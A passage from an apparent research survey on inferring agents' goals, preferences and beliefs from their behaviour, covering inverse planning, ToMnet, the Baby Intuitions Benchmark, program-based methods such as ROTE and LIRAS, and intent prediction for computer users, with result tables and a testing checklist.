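The theory also assumes that the observer knows the dynamics and the amount of noise in the agent's choices, and that the reward function is a weighted sum of known features. It further assumes that the agent plans well in whatever dynamics the observer selects. If the agent does not, the guarantee still holds, but with an added error proportional to how far the agent falls short. The simulated agents satisfied all these assumptions, so the fivefold saving is best read as what the method can do when its model of the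 agent is right.

### Agents that are still learning

People often have to find out what they like. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before settling on thrillers, and an observer that assumes the early choices were informed will infer tastes the person doesn't have. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that sees the actions, but not the rewards, of an agent that is still learning what it likes.

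They consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner may explore in any way, as long as its average shortfall from the best possible behaviour tends to zero. A Boltzmann learner makes softmax choices based on its current estimates, which become accurate over time.

| What the observer tries to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Open |
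| The softmax probabilities that the true rewards imply | Impossible | Open |
| The size of each reward or action value | Impossible | Possible |

If the agent is a no-regret learner, the observer can guess that the agent's latest action is the best one. For a single repeated choice with rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is then at most 1 more than the agent's. But the observer isn't guaranteed to learn anything about the rewards beyond which action is best. For example, always picking the first option is optimal if that option gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, but also if all the options give the same reward. The agent's behaviour is identical in both cases, so the observer must be badly wrong about the rewards in one of them, however long it watches.

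A Boltzmann learner reveals more because it keeps choosing worse options, at rates that depend on their rewards. The observer counts how often the agent picks each option and infers the rewards from those frequencies. If someone picks thrillers 60 per cent of the time and comedies 30 per cent, and the softmax has β = 1, then thrillers are worth log 2, or about 0.69, more than comedies. The agent's early exploration distorts the counts, but its share of the record shrinks as the record grows, and so does the average error. The error bound is weak for options that the agent rarely picks.

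In their positive result for several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues recover the value of each action, but they assume that the values in each state add up to a known total. This assumption fixes the one number per state that shaping is free to change. Their guarantee therefore doesn't resolve the ambiguity between r and r′ in the hall.

All these results assume that the agent does not change its behaviour because it knows someone is watching. If it does, its observed choices no longer show what it would do unwatched.

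### A checklist for choosing what to observe

1. List the goals that the observer needs to tell apart, including dull ones such as "take whatever is nearest". Run a planner with each goal in each available environment. If two goals produce the same behaviour everywhere, find another environment before collecting more episodes.
2. Check the size of the differences as well. A choice that splits 50.2 to 49.8 is useless with a few hundred episodes.
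3. Make sure that the agent can reach every candidate object, and vary which one is nearest, so that a preference doesn't look like a dislike of walking.
4. If the forecast is for changed dynamics, watch the agent under at least two different dynamics. New starting positions are not a substitute.
5. Include some tasks where the agent's goal is clear from other evidence, and use them to test the assumed planner. Without such tasks, repeat the inference with a different planner and trust only the conclusions that survive.
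6. Find out how familiar the agent is with the task. If it is still learning, leave out the early episodes or claim no more than its favourite action.
7. After fitting a reward function, search for a very different one that fits almost as well, and compare their predictions in the environment that matters. If they disagree, watch the agent there next, or in whichever available environment separates them most.

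## Testing the observer on new agents and new environments

An observer can infer the wrong goal even from behaviour that reveals the right one, because its weights encode the agents and maps it trained on. Training pushes its predictions towards the Bayesian answer only for examples from the same distribution as the training data. To find out how far to trust the observer on other examples, a researcher has to test it on something new and specify exactly what is new.

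### Five kinds of novelty

| What is new | Example | Tested with ToMnet? |
|---|---|---|
| A map from the same generator | Walls and objects in new places | Yes, in every experiment |
| An agent from the same population | A newly trained network with familiar eyesight and a familiar favourite object | Yes, with 120 neural-network agents |
| A kind of agent absent from training | A fairly random agent, for an observer trained on near-deterministic ones | Only with agents that have no goals |
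| Dynamics absent from training | Objects that suddenly swap places | Only in one version of the false-belief experiment |
| A combination of familiar elements | A familiar kind of eyesight with a favourite that never went with it in training | No |

ToMnet's main results cover new maps and new agents of familiar kinds. Each of the three species of neural-network agent appeared in training with each of the four favourite objects, so no test agent had a new combination of species and favourite object. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) object in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* that it is hard to measure how abstract or flexible an observer's reasoning is when training and test episodes come from the same distribution.

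New dynamics are especially hard for ToMnet because none of its inputs describes them. If the floor turns to ice, so that one step carries an agent to the next wall, an inverse planner needs only the new rule. ToMnet could learn about the ice only from past episodes, and its character net would have to encode the sliding as if it were a trait of the agent, which its training would not have prepared it to do.

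### A confident mistake

The random agents show how badly an observer can predict an unfamiliar population. Suppose an observer trained only on near-deterministic agents (α = 0.01) sees a new agent move left once. By the Dirichlet formula, it predicts another left with probability 0.96, but if the agent comes from the more random population (α = 3), the correct probability is 0.25. Such an agent takes a different action three times out of four, and the observer had given each of those actions a probability of about 0.01.

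A second observation doesn't fix the observer's overconfidence. If the agent next moves right, the observer gives left and right a probability of 49 per cent each and the other three actions 1.5 per cent between them. An agent from the more random population actually takes one of those three actions 53 per cent of the time.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained separate ToMnet observers on different species of agent and tested each on the other species. They measured the average KL divergence between an agent's true action probabilities and the ones ToMnet predicted after seeing one past episode, where zero means a perfect prediction. ToMnet predicted new agents better when they came from the species it had trained on. The table gives the divergences that exact Bayesian inference would produce.

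| Population the observer expects | Tested on near-deterministic agents | Tested on more random agents |
|---|---|---|
| Near-deterministic | 0.15 | 2.02 |
| More random | 1.33 | 0.12 |
| Half of each | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Overestimating an agent's regularity increases the loss more than underestimating it, because log loss is very high for confident errors. An observer that allows for both populations is never the best for either, but its worst result is far better than the others' worst.

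The disadvantage of an observer trained on the mixture shrinks with more evidence. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it with five past episodes, which is plenty for telling the two species apart, because all five moves are the same for 92 per cent of near-deterministic agents but for fewer than 1 per cent of the more random ones. An observer that expects only near-deterministic agents gains much less from the same five episodes. Its divergence on the more random agents is still 1.11, compared with 0.09 for an observer with the right prior.

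A mixture covers only the kinds of agent included in it. An agent that always walks to the nearest object goes left on one map and up on another, so an observer trained on this mixture would probably treat it as one of the more random agents. More episodes wouldn't help, because using the objects' positions wouldn't have improved the network's predictions during training.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

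Gandhi and colleagues built their benchmark to test new combinations of familiar elements. It uses a method from infant research called violation of expectation. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so researchers can show an infant two outcomes and time how long it looks at each.

Each episode starts with eight familiarisation trials, short animations in which a simple shape moves around a 10 × 10 grid. A test trial follows in two versions, one with an expected outcome and one with an unexpected outcome. Only the expected outcome makes sense given what the agent wants, although the unexpected one looks more like the earlier trials. There are five tasks, each with 1,000 pairs of outcomes.

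| Task | What the familiarisation trials show | More surprising outcome | Less surprising outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | The agent keeps going to one of two objects, always in about the same place | It goes to the same place, where the other object now is | It goes to the same object in its new place |
| Multi-agent | The agent keeps choosing one object, in varying places | The same agent takes the other object | A new agent takes the other object |
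| Inaccessible goal | The agent keeps choosing one object | It takes the other object although it could reach its favourite | It takes the other object when walls enclose its favourite |
| Efficient action | The agent takes the shortest way round a barrier | It makes the same detour when the barrier is gone | It goes straight to the object |
| Instrumental action | The agent fetches a key to remove a barrier around an object | It fetches the key when nothing blocks the object | It goes straight to the object |

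The efficient-action task also has a part in which the agent has taken inefficient paths from the start, so another inefficient path should be less surprising from this agent than from an efficient one. The instrumental-action task has a part in which the barrier still blocks the object, so fetching the key is the expected outcome.

The model's surprise is its largest prediction error at any step. It passes a pair if this error is larger for the unexpected outcome than for the expected one, and guessing would pass 50 per cent of pairs.

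Before the test, a model can train on 28,000 background episodes of four simpler kinds, which contain only expected outcomes. In one kind, an agent walks across the grid to a single object. In another, it chooses consistently between two objects right beside it. No training episode has an agent walking a long way to choose between objects, so the model has to combine what it learned from these two kinds.

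### Object or place

The preference task is based on a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward. Infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. Then the toys changed places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, although the reach to the left was more like the movements they had seen before.

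Suppose an agent has always taken a pink object in the north and ignored a green one farther away in the south. At least three rules would have predicted this behaviour. The table shows what each rule predicts on four new maps.

| New map | "Takes pink" | "Goes north" | "Takes the nearest object" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same places, pink nearer | Pink | Pink | Pink |
| Same places, green nearer | Pink | Pink | Green |
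| Places swapped, pink nearer | Pink | Green | Pink |
| Places swapped, green nearer | Pink | Green | Green |

If the agent prefers pink, "goes north" and "takes the nearest object" are each right on two of the four maps, so an average over all four would not distinguish them. On the swapped maps alone, "takes pink" scores 100 per cent, "takes the nearest object" 50 and "goes north" zero. The benchmark uses swapped maps and controls the distances so that preferred objects aren't consistently nearer. A score far below 50 therefore suggests that a model has learned places, and a score around 50 suggests that it isn't using the familiarisation trials.

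### Models tested on the benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues tried three networks that follow ToMnet's design. Each one encodes the eight familiarisation trials separately, averages the results into a character embedding, and uses the embedding to make predictions on the test trial. Two predict the agent's next move. One of them encodes each move independently, and the other is a recurrent network that processes the moves in order. The third, also recurrent, predicts the next video frame.

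*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) uses inverse planning instead. Its model estimates how strongly each agent prefers each object and how efficiently the agent moves, and carries both estimates over from trial to trial.

Suppose the model starts with a count of one for each of two objects and adds one whenever the agent chooses that object. After eight choices of the blue object, it gives blue a probability of 9/10 for the next trial. If the agent then goes to the red object, the probability that red is the goal rises from 0.1 to nearly 1, a change of about 0.9. Going to blue would change the probabilities by only 0.1. For a new agent, the model starts again from equal probabilities, so either choice changes them by 0.5. When walls enclose the blue object, the model removes it from the possible goals,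 so the agent's move to red doesn't change the probabilities.

The model measures surprise in the same way when the efficiency estimate changes, and it also measures surprise when no goal explains a move well. A small classifier turns each measure into a plausibility rating, and the trial's plausibility is the product of the three ratings.

Two neural models came later. Hein and Diepold applied a video transformer in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) introduced IRENE in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*. IRENE represents each frame as a graph in which every agent, object and wall is a node and the links show their spatial relations. A transformer then summarises the familiarisation trials.

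The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly. IRENE's scores, from 2024, are the most recent available. The review of work on the benchmark in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) includes no later model.

| Task | Independent moves | Recurrent, moves | Recurrent, video | Video transformer | IRENE | Bayesian model |
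|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficient action, average | 88.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 77.1 | 94.7 | 96.0 |
| – inefficient agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| Instrumental action, average | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 84.7 | 71.5 | 98.5 |
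| – barrier blocks the object | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 99.7 |

The original networks had learned their training tasks well but failed the preference task in two ways. The network that encodes moves independently scored 26.3 per cent because it had learned to expect the agent to go to a particular place rather than a particular object. The recurrent networks predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object in about 70 per cent of trials. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the recurrent encoders, trained on very short walks to adjacent objects, did not generalise to the longer walks in the test.

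All three networks were very good at predicting the shortest route to an object. The recurrent ones predicted it even for agents that had wandered in all eight familiarisation trials. Their fairly good scores on inaccessible goals don't show that they learned what the agent prefers, because a model can get the same scores by learning only that agents go to objects they can reach. When one object is walled in, only one possible goal remains, so the prediction error is smaller.

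Unfamiliar shapes hurt performance less than unfamiliar combinations did. When Gandhi and colleagues gave the agents and objects new shapes, the video network's score for predicting a straight path after the barrier disappeared fell only from 99.2 to 98.5 per cent, but its score on inaccessible goals fell from 74.0 to 61.7 per cent.

The Bayesian model's near-perfect scores show that the familiarisation trials contain enough evidence to solve the tasks. The scores are weaker evidence about learning, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues supplied the rules of the grid, including what keys do, and tuned the classifiers on synthetic data. Bortoletto and colleagues left the model out of their comparison because the synthetic data resembled the test set and the model used its own measure of surprise.

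### Scores that flatter

IRENE scored 74.9 per cent on the multi-agent task, which supposedly requires tracking which agent prefers which object. Yet it did no better than guessing on the preference task, which has only one agent to track.

One of Bortoletto and colleagues' experiments suggests an explanation. They trained a version of IRENE whose graph linked only things on neighbouring squares, which often left the agent unconnected to anything. Its multi-agent score rose to 98.2 per cent, while its preference score was 49.8 and its score for predicting a straight path fell to 31.7. A network this poor at predicting where agents go is unlikely to have inferred their goals. It may simply have reacted to the appearance of a new agent, which distinguishes the two outcomes.

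Averages can mislead too. When Bortoletto and colleagues left the key-and-barrier episodes out of training, IRENE's average on instrumental action rose from 71.5 to 80.4. Without those episodes, the network did not learn that barriers matter, so it predicted that the agent would go straight to the object. That is correct when the barrier is missing or irrelevant, and it scored 84.8 and 92.7 in those cases. When the barrier blocked the object, its score fell from 83.5 to about 64. Training only on walks to a single object raised the average further, to about 87, higher than that of any other neural model in the table.

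The benchmark's name also implies that infants can do more than they have been shown to do. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed its animations to 11-month-olds over video calls, with 47 to 49 infants per task in the main experiment. The infants looked significantly longer at the unexpected outcome when an agent switched objects (p = 0.049) and when an efficient agent took a needless detour (p = 0.008). A smaller experiment had found the same two effects. Looking times did not differ significantly on the other tasks. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the infants may not have understood the key, and that new walls may have made the grid look like a different place. A model that passes all five tasks therefore matches the designers' idea of good reasoning about agents, which goes beyond what infants have shown on these animations.

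Treger and Ullman tested a related kind of novelty, actors that the network had never seen. Two objects swap places, and the network has to predict whether the actor will move left or right. Animate actors, such as people, follow the object they went to before, while inanimate ones, such as suitcases, repeat their earlier path. The network first sees how the actor responds to one swap, which shows which kind of actor it is. After training on 640 sequences and then 640 more, a plain network was right 75 per cent of the time with familiar actors and new objects. When the additional training and the test used new actors, accuracy was only 65 per cent. A network that also received the label "animate" or "inanimate" scored 100 per cent. The label determines the answer in this dataset, so the perfect score isn't surprising. The plain network's difficulty is more informative, because it failed to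 use the evidence in the demonstration.

### ToMnet-N and false beliefs

Training examples that resemble the test can make an observer look more capable than it is. Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin examine this problem in a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), *ToM4AI 2025*. They built an open-source successor to ToMnet, called ToMnet-N, with three changes meant to discourage shortcuts:

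- It predicts one action at a time and builds up a path from these predictions, instead of producing several kinds of forecast at once.
- It has no mental-state net, so it can't rely on cues from the current episode's history.
- Its maps come from Wave Function Collapse, an algorithm that fills in a grid piece by piece under local rules and produces more varied layouts.

ToMnet-N predicted paths accurately, including in a version of the Sally–Anne test. But about 10 per cent of its training consisted of false-belief scenarios, and Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin conclude that it had mostly learned to recognise patterns in those scenarios. They think real machine theory of mind may require something other than ToMnet's kind of meta-learning.

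Their suspicion is reasonable, but they report no accuracy figures and no comparison with a network trained without those scenarios. The missing comparison matters most, because ToMnet's results were similar when Rabinowitz and colleagues left swaps out of its training. Direct practice therefore can't fully explain those results, though a simple rule about distance still could. Removing the mental-state net also has a drawback, because ToMnet predicted neural-network agents less accurately without it.

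### Finding the part that fails

When a whole network fails on a new kind of test, the score doesn't show which step went wrong. Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda addressed this in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task* by splitting the task into modules.

In one game, a large treat and a small one are placed in two of five boxes, and the treats may then be moved. An opponent picks first, choosing the box where it believes the large treat is. The player wants the best remaining treat. Sometimes a screen blocks the opponent's view, so it may not know about a treat or may have a false belief about where one is. A player that works out what the opponent believes can take the large treat when the opponent opens the wrong box.

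Michelson and colleagues first wrote a player out of simple rules, with separate modules for what each side sees, believes and chooses. It made the right choice every time. They then replaced modules with small neural networks. The only training signal was whether the player's final choice was correct, so no network received labels for what the opponent saw or believed. There were four training sets, each including the one before:

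1. No opponent.
2. Opponents that know where both treats are.
3. Opponents that missed the large treat or both treats.
4. All other cases, including false beliefs.

For each setting, the researchers trained 20 players and kept the three with the lowest validation loss. The hardest test used the cases found only in the fourth set, and random choice would be right 20 per cent of the time.

The module for the player's own view of the treats generalised almost perfectly, even when trained on games without an opponent. The module for the player's own beliefs reached 88 per cent. The modules for the treats the opponent saw and for the opponent's beliefs generalised once training included opponents with missing knowledge. The module for when the screen blocked the opponent's view did worst, at 40 to 52 per cent after training on any of the simpler sets.

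Part of the reason is that a module can't learn to track what an opponent saw from narrow training data. If every opponent in training knows where the treats are, a module that always outputs "the opponent saw everything" makes no mistakes. This is the same problem as unidentifiable goals, but it occurs in a trained component.

Michelson and colleagues then tested whether first-person experience could fill the gap. They made the player's modules and the opponent's modules share weights, on the theory that people understand others by imagining being in their place. Sharing gave no consistent improvement. They also tried randomly hiding parts of the scene from the player, so that it too would lack information, but this helped only with predicting which treats the opponent saw. The networks were small and, unlike ToMnet, never trained on what opponents did, so the results don't rule out that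 training on the behaviour of many opponents would have worked better.

### A test protocol

A researcher can test the observer by changing one thing at a time, starting with familiar agents on new maps and then testing new agents on the same kinds of map. The next tests leave a whole kind of agent out of training and, separately, one set of dynamics. If the tests hold out combinations, every element should still appear in training. ToMnet's three species and four favourite objects make twelve combinations, for example, and a researcher could hold out three of them so that the other nine still include every species and every favourite.

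Splitting the data by agent rather than by episode prevents the observer from recognising test agents it saw in training. Agents that share an origin, such as ToMnet's groups of four made from one trained network, should all go in either the training set or the test set. One set of agents and maps should stay unused until the design is final.

Run some simple predictors on every split:

- **Visit frequency** picks whatever the agent chose most often in the past. In Doering and colleagues' simulated town, it was right 15.4 per cent of the time on new agents. Their observer with named desires and beliefs overtook it only once a fifth of the walk was visible.
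- **Nearest object** ignores the agent's past. If it scores well, the maps are too easy.
- **Trajectory only** is the same kind of network without past episodes. The gap between it and the full observer measures how much knowing the agent helps.

A performance ceiling is also useful, such as the score of the inverse planner that Doering and colleagues ran. Without one, a low score could mean either that the observer is poor or that no observer could have predicted the agent.

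The pattern of errors then helps to locate the fault:

| Pattern | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Good on new maps, poor on new agents | The network memorised its training agents | Train on more agents, not more episodes |
| Loss on a new kind of agent is worse than for a uniform guess (1.61 with five actions) | The learned prior is too narrow | Add more varied agents to the mixture |
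| Far below 50 per cent when two objects swap places | It learned a place instead of an object | Move the objects between past episodes |
| Right only when the preferred object is nearer | It predicts the nearest object | Train on more maps where the favourite is further away |
| Each skill works alone but not together | Training never required both at once | Train on some combinations and test on others |
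| It predicts the old routes under new dynamics | It learned typical routes and not how to plan | Vary the dynamics in training, or use a planner |
| High on one part of a task, near or below chance on its counterpart | One simple rule happens to suit the first part | Report the parts separately |
| The score is the same with another agent's past episodes | It isn't using the character embedding | Use queries that the current path can't answer |

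## Choosing between a trained network, a planning model and written programs

A trained network needs data from many agents, and an inverse planner needs a correct model of how agents plan and move. A third option, dating from 2025, needs neither because a language model writes the hypotheses about the agent, either as short programs or as a planning problem. The best choice depends largely on whether the designer can supply the data or the model.

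### A network and a planner on the same walks

In their simulated town, Doering and colleagues ran an inverse planner on the same 480 test walks as their network with named desires and beliefs. The planner's prior for each of the 24 places comes from how often the agent went there in ten past episodes. After each step of the current walk, the planner updates the probabilities with

P(next position v | goal g) ∝ exp(−β × distance from v to g).

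Doering and colleagues chose β using separate walks. The table shows how often, in per cent, each method's first choice of destination was correct for known agents.

| Share of the walk seen | Inverse planner | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30.2 | 31.7 |
| 50% | 34.8 | 36.3 |
| 60% | 38.1 | 40.6 |
| 90% | 67.7 | 58.5 |
| 100% | 93.1 | 55.6 |

Midway through a walk, the route still fits several destinations, so the prior matters more than at the end. A prior based on ten past episodes is crude, because a place that someone visits one time in twenty has a 60 per cent chance of not appearing in them. The network has learned from other walks which places tend to go together, which may help it fill some of these gaps.

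The network's lead on known agents is small, though, and Doering and colleagues report it only between 40 and 60 per cent of the way through the walk. At the halfway point it amounts to about seven walks out of 480, which could easily be chance. On new agents, the planner led at the same point, by 40.4 to 36.1 per cent. The network had only 15 agents to learn from, and its prior probably fits them better than it fits new agents, whereas the planner's prior comes entirely from the agent it is watching. In a test with unfamiliar combinations of false beliefs, the planner also led a quarter of the way through the walk, by 24.8 to 19.4 per cent on known agents and 29.8 to 17.3 per cent on new ones.

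The simulated pedestrians take nearly the shortest path, as the planner assumes, and by the end of the walk only one destination fits the whole route. The network's averaging over steps explains part of the gap at the end, but the planner also leads by 9 points with a tenth of the walk still hidden. The planner has the walking distance between every pair of points. The network receives only coordinates, so it has to learn from examples that two places on opposite sides of a wall may be far apart on foot.

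Doering and colleagues treat the planner as an approximate upper limit on accuracy, which is reasonable in a simulated town where the planner's movement model matches the simulator's. The near-perfect inverse planner on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark had a similar advantage because its designers gave it the rules of the grid. Real pedestrians stroll, avoid busy roads and change their minds. Because the planner multiplies the evidence from every step, a wrong movement model can lead it to assign a very high probability to the wrong destination.

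### When both the goal and the movement are uncertain

Suppose an agent takes ten steps along a corridor towards a café, then changes its mind and heads for a library at the other end. With β = 1, a step towards a goal is 7.4 times as likely as a step away from it. If the planner assumes that the goal never changes and starts with equal priors, the agent must take ten steps back before the library is as likely as the café. If the planner instead allows a 1 per cent chance of a switch at each step, the library's probability rises from about 0.002 to 0.84 after three steps back.

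Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, build in this kind of switching and also estimate how directly the agent moves. Their movement rule is

P(next position | goal) ∝ exp(−α × extra distance),

where the extra distance is how much the step lengthens the trip compared with the shortest route. The parameter α plays the same role as β, and most earlier methods fix it in advance. Here the observer starts with a broad distribution over α and repeats four steps for each new position:

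1. Allow for the chance that the agent has just switched goals.
2. For each candidate goal, work out how likely the latest step was, averaging over the plausible values of α.
3. Update the probability of each goal, and the distribution of α for that goal.
4. Simulate a few hundred future paths, shared among the goals according to their probabilities, and count where they lead.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on 500 simulated trajectories with 45 candidate goals. The agents changed goals every 30 to 100 steps and varied widely in how directly they moved. The team also ran versions with a fixed goal, a fixed α of 4, or both, to measure what each part contributes.

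| Version | Average probability given to the true goal | Accuracy of predicted positions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal, fixed α | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Fixed goal, estimated α | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Switching goal, fixed α | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Switching goal, estimated α | 0.34 | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement comes from allowing the agent's goal to change. Estimating α without allowing goal switches doesn't help, because an agent that turns round to pursue a new goal looks like one that moves erratically.

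The simulated agents followed the assumed movement rule, so a test on real pedestrians is more informative. On standard recordings from five scenes, the method's average position error over the next 4.8 seconds was between 0.34 and 0.46 metres. Three learned predictors had errors between 0.54 and 1.47 metres when Yin and colleagues averaged over 20 forecasts. Researchers usually score such predictors on the best of 20 forecasts, and by that measure one of them, SingularTrajectory, had errors of 0.13 to 0.35 metres. Yin and colleagues object that a robot can't pick the best forecast before it knows where the person went. That seems right, but their comparison isn't quite even either, because their method used each person's whole path so far, whereas the learned predictors normally use 3.2 seconds of it.

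The method needs no training and runs quickly. In eight experiments, a person changed the goals of a flying robot and a four-legged robot as they moved, and an update took 1.83 milliseconds on average on an ordinary desktop computer. But the designer still has to supply a list of candidate goals and a map of how hard each place is to cross. The method describes the agent's movement with only one unknown number, which measures how closely the agent follows the easiest route. If someone consistently avoids a busy road that the map marks as easy, the method can only treat this as noise.

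### Programs as hypotheses

Some behaviour is easier to describe as a routine than as the pursuit of a goal. A guard who walks along a wall until it ends and then turns right doesn't need a destination. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, use a language model to write such routines as Python programs. Their method is called ROTE, short for "Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables", and it works as follows:

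1. Give the language model the agent's observed states and actions and a description of the environment, and ask for a short program that would behave the same way. Repeat this to collect 30 programs.
2. Give each program a prior equal to the probability that the language model assigned to its text. This tends to favour short programs.
3. Run each program on the past states. The action it picks gets a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. Multiply the probabilities of the actions that the agent actually took, then multiply the result by the prior.
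4. Replace programs that fail to run or that predict almost nothing correctly, and make the weights add up to one.
5. Run the programs on the current state and predict the action with the most total weight behind it.

This is Bayesian inference again, with programs in place of goals. The small ε prevents an occasional mistake from ruling out a program. For example, if ε is 0.1 and there are six actions, a correct prediction contributes a factor of 0.9 and a wrong one a factor of 0.02. Each extra mistake therefore divides a program's relative weight by 45, and after twenty steps one or two programs are likely to have nearly all the weight. Consistent with this, Jha and colleagues found that using only the best program worked about as well as using all 30.

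The first environment, Construction, is a 10 × 10 grid with walls and coloured blocks. Ten hand-written agents follow routines there, such as patrolling left and right or carrying a green block to a corner. Ten people acted out the same routines from descriptions. The second environment, Partnr, is a simulated home in which an assistant controlled by a language model does chores, and the observer predicts which of 19 high-level tools the assistant will use next.

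The table compares ROTE with two of the alternatives, showing each method's best result across three small language models. AutoToM uses a language model to propose goals and beliefs, then applies Bayesian inverse planning. The figures are percentages of correct predictions, and those for Construction cover predictions several steps ahead.

| Behaviour to predict | ROTE | Language model asked directly | AutoToM |
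|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in Construction | 52.2 | 34.0 | 20.2 |
| People in Construction | 32.9 | 17.6 | 15.6 |
| Assistant in Partnr | 53.7 | 33.3 | 5.0 |

With six actions, a random guess is right 17 per cent of the time, so neither alternative predicted people's actions better than chance. AutoToM's scores are weak evidence about inverse planning in general, because it scored exactly zero with two of the three language models, which suggests that it often failed to produce a usable answer.

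ROTE also beat a neural network similar to ToMnet, even though the network had trained on about 900 recordings of the same ten scripted agents. But both methods received only the current episode when making a prediction, so the comparison didn't test ToMnet's use of past episodes.

Construction suits ROTE well because most of its agents are short programs. The Partnr result is better evidence that the method works more widely, since a language model controls that agent. Jha and colleagues report that ROTE predicts people as accurately, on average, as other people do, based on a study with 25 human predictors. However, people did better than ROTE when the agent had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, which matters for goal inference. ROTE did better on repetitive routines such as "move up if possible, otherwise down".

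To test transfer, Jha and colleagues gave ROTE 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour, then moved the agent to a different map. ROTE predicted the agent's next ten actions using the same programs and weights. It was less accurate than on the original map but still significantly more accurate than every alternative. A program such as "follow the wall" can still work on a new map because it refers to walls instead of particular squares.

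ROTE takes longer to make its first prediction than a neural network or a single question to a language model, because it has to write 30 programs first. After that, it only has to run the programs, while the other methods based on language models must generate new text for every step. The time ROTE needs therefore grows far more slowly as forecasts get longer.

The programs are readable, but they don't necessarily explain the agent. One published program for Construction moves the agent to a random free square unless it is standing on a block, which it then picks up. In another example, the language model summarised a patrolling agent's behaviour as "essentially random exploration". Jha and colleagues say that ROTE predicts only actions, and that nobody has yet tested whether its programs match the way people reason about one another.

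### Letting a language model build the planner

A language model can instead write the parts of an inverse planner that designers normally write by hand. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) call this approach LIRAS in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*. Its input is a text description of the situation and a series of images of the agent moving.

The language model translates the rules into a formal planning language, specifying the kinds of object, their properties and what each action does. It then lists what the agent might want or believe, what it can see, and what its actions might cost. It reads the images one grid square at a time to recover the states, and the program works out the actions from those states. Standard Bayesian inverse planning then infers what the agent wants and believes, using a softmax model of its choices. If the generated code doesn't run, the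 system tries again.

Ying and colleagues tested LIRAS on puzzles from cognitive science. In one, a student walks round a campus to choose a food truck but can't see all the trucks. In another, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to collect packages. In a third, a player needs keys to open doors on the way to a gem, and the written rules for the keys vary. The table shows the correlation between each system's ratings and the average ratings of human participants.

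| Judgement | LIRAS | OpenAI's o3 | LIRAS without Bayesian inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| Gems: a key opens one door | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gems: keys are reusable | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Gems: a key opens a door of another colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | −0.11 |

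For the last column, the same language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote the rules and the agent model but then estimated the answers itself. Its poor results show that describing a planning problem correctly is much easier than inferring an agent's goals from its actions. LIRAS uses the language model only for the description.

In one maze, the player walks past some blue keys and heads for another blue key. If each key opens only one door, this suggests the player wants gem B. If keys are reusable, the same key also opens the way to gem A, and both people and LIRAS rated the two gems about equally likely. The other systems still chose gem B. A network trained under the first rule would need new examples to handle the second, while LIRAS needs one new sentence.

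These scores measure agreement with people, who could be wrong about the agent. Models newer than o3 may also have narrowed the gap. LIRAS also needs an input description that lists the available actions, the size of the grid and rules a person would take for granted, such as that nobody can walk through buildings. The method works only for environments with separate, countable states, and it doesn't yet handle agents that compete.

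### What a computer user is trying to do

Few real tasks fit such a description. Nobody has a complete set of rules for how a person uses Photoshop, or a list of everything they might want to make with it, so researchers who study computer users tend to give recordings directly to models that process images and text. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) defines a version of next-action prediction in which the observer receives a stream of actions and screenshots and describes the user's next actions in ordinary language.

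In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results on intent. They recorded 54 people who were new to the relevant features of ten programs, including Photoshop, PowerPoint and Excel. The 120 sessions total 67.5 hours. The tasks were open-ended, and the participants said aloud what they were doing and why.

These comments supply the goal labels that recordings of real people usually lack. Yang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the user's immediate intent, such as creating a progress bar, from the comments and the video, and write three plausible but wrong alternatives. They checked the resulting questions and kept 89 per cent, or about 1,300. The models under test received 32 frames from each clip, without sound, and chose among the four answers. A stricter score counts an answer as correct only if the model also picks the right intent over each wrong one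 in separate pairwise comparisons.

| Model | Correct intent, four choices (%) | Stricter score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4 | 65.4 |
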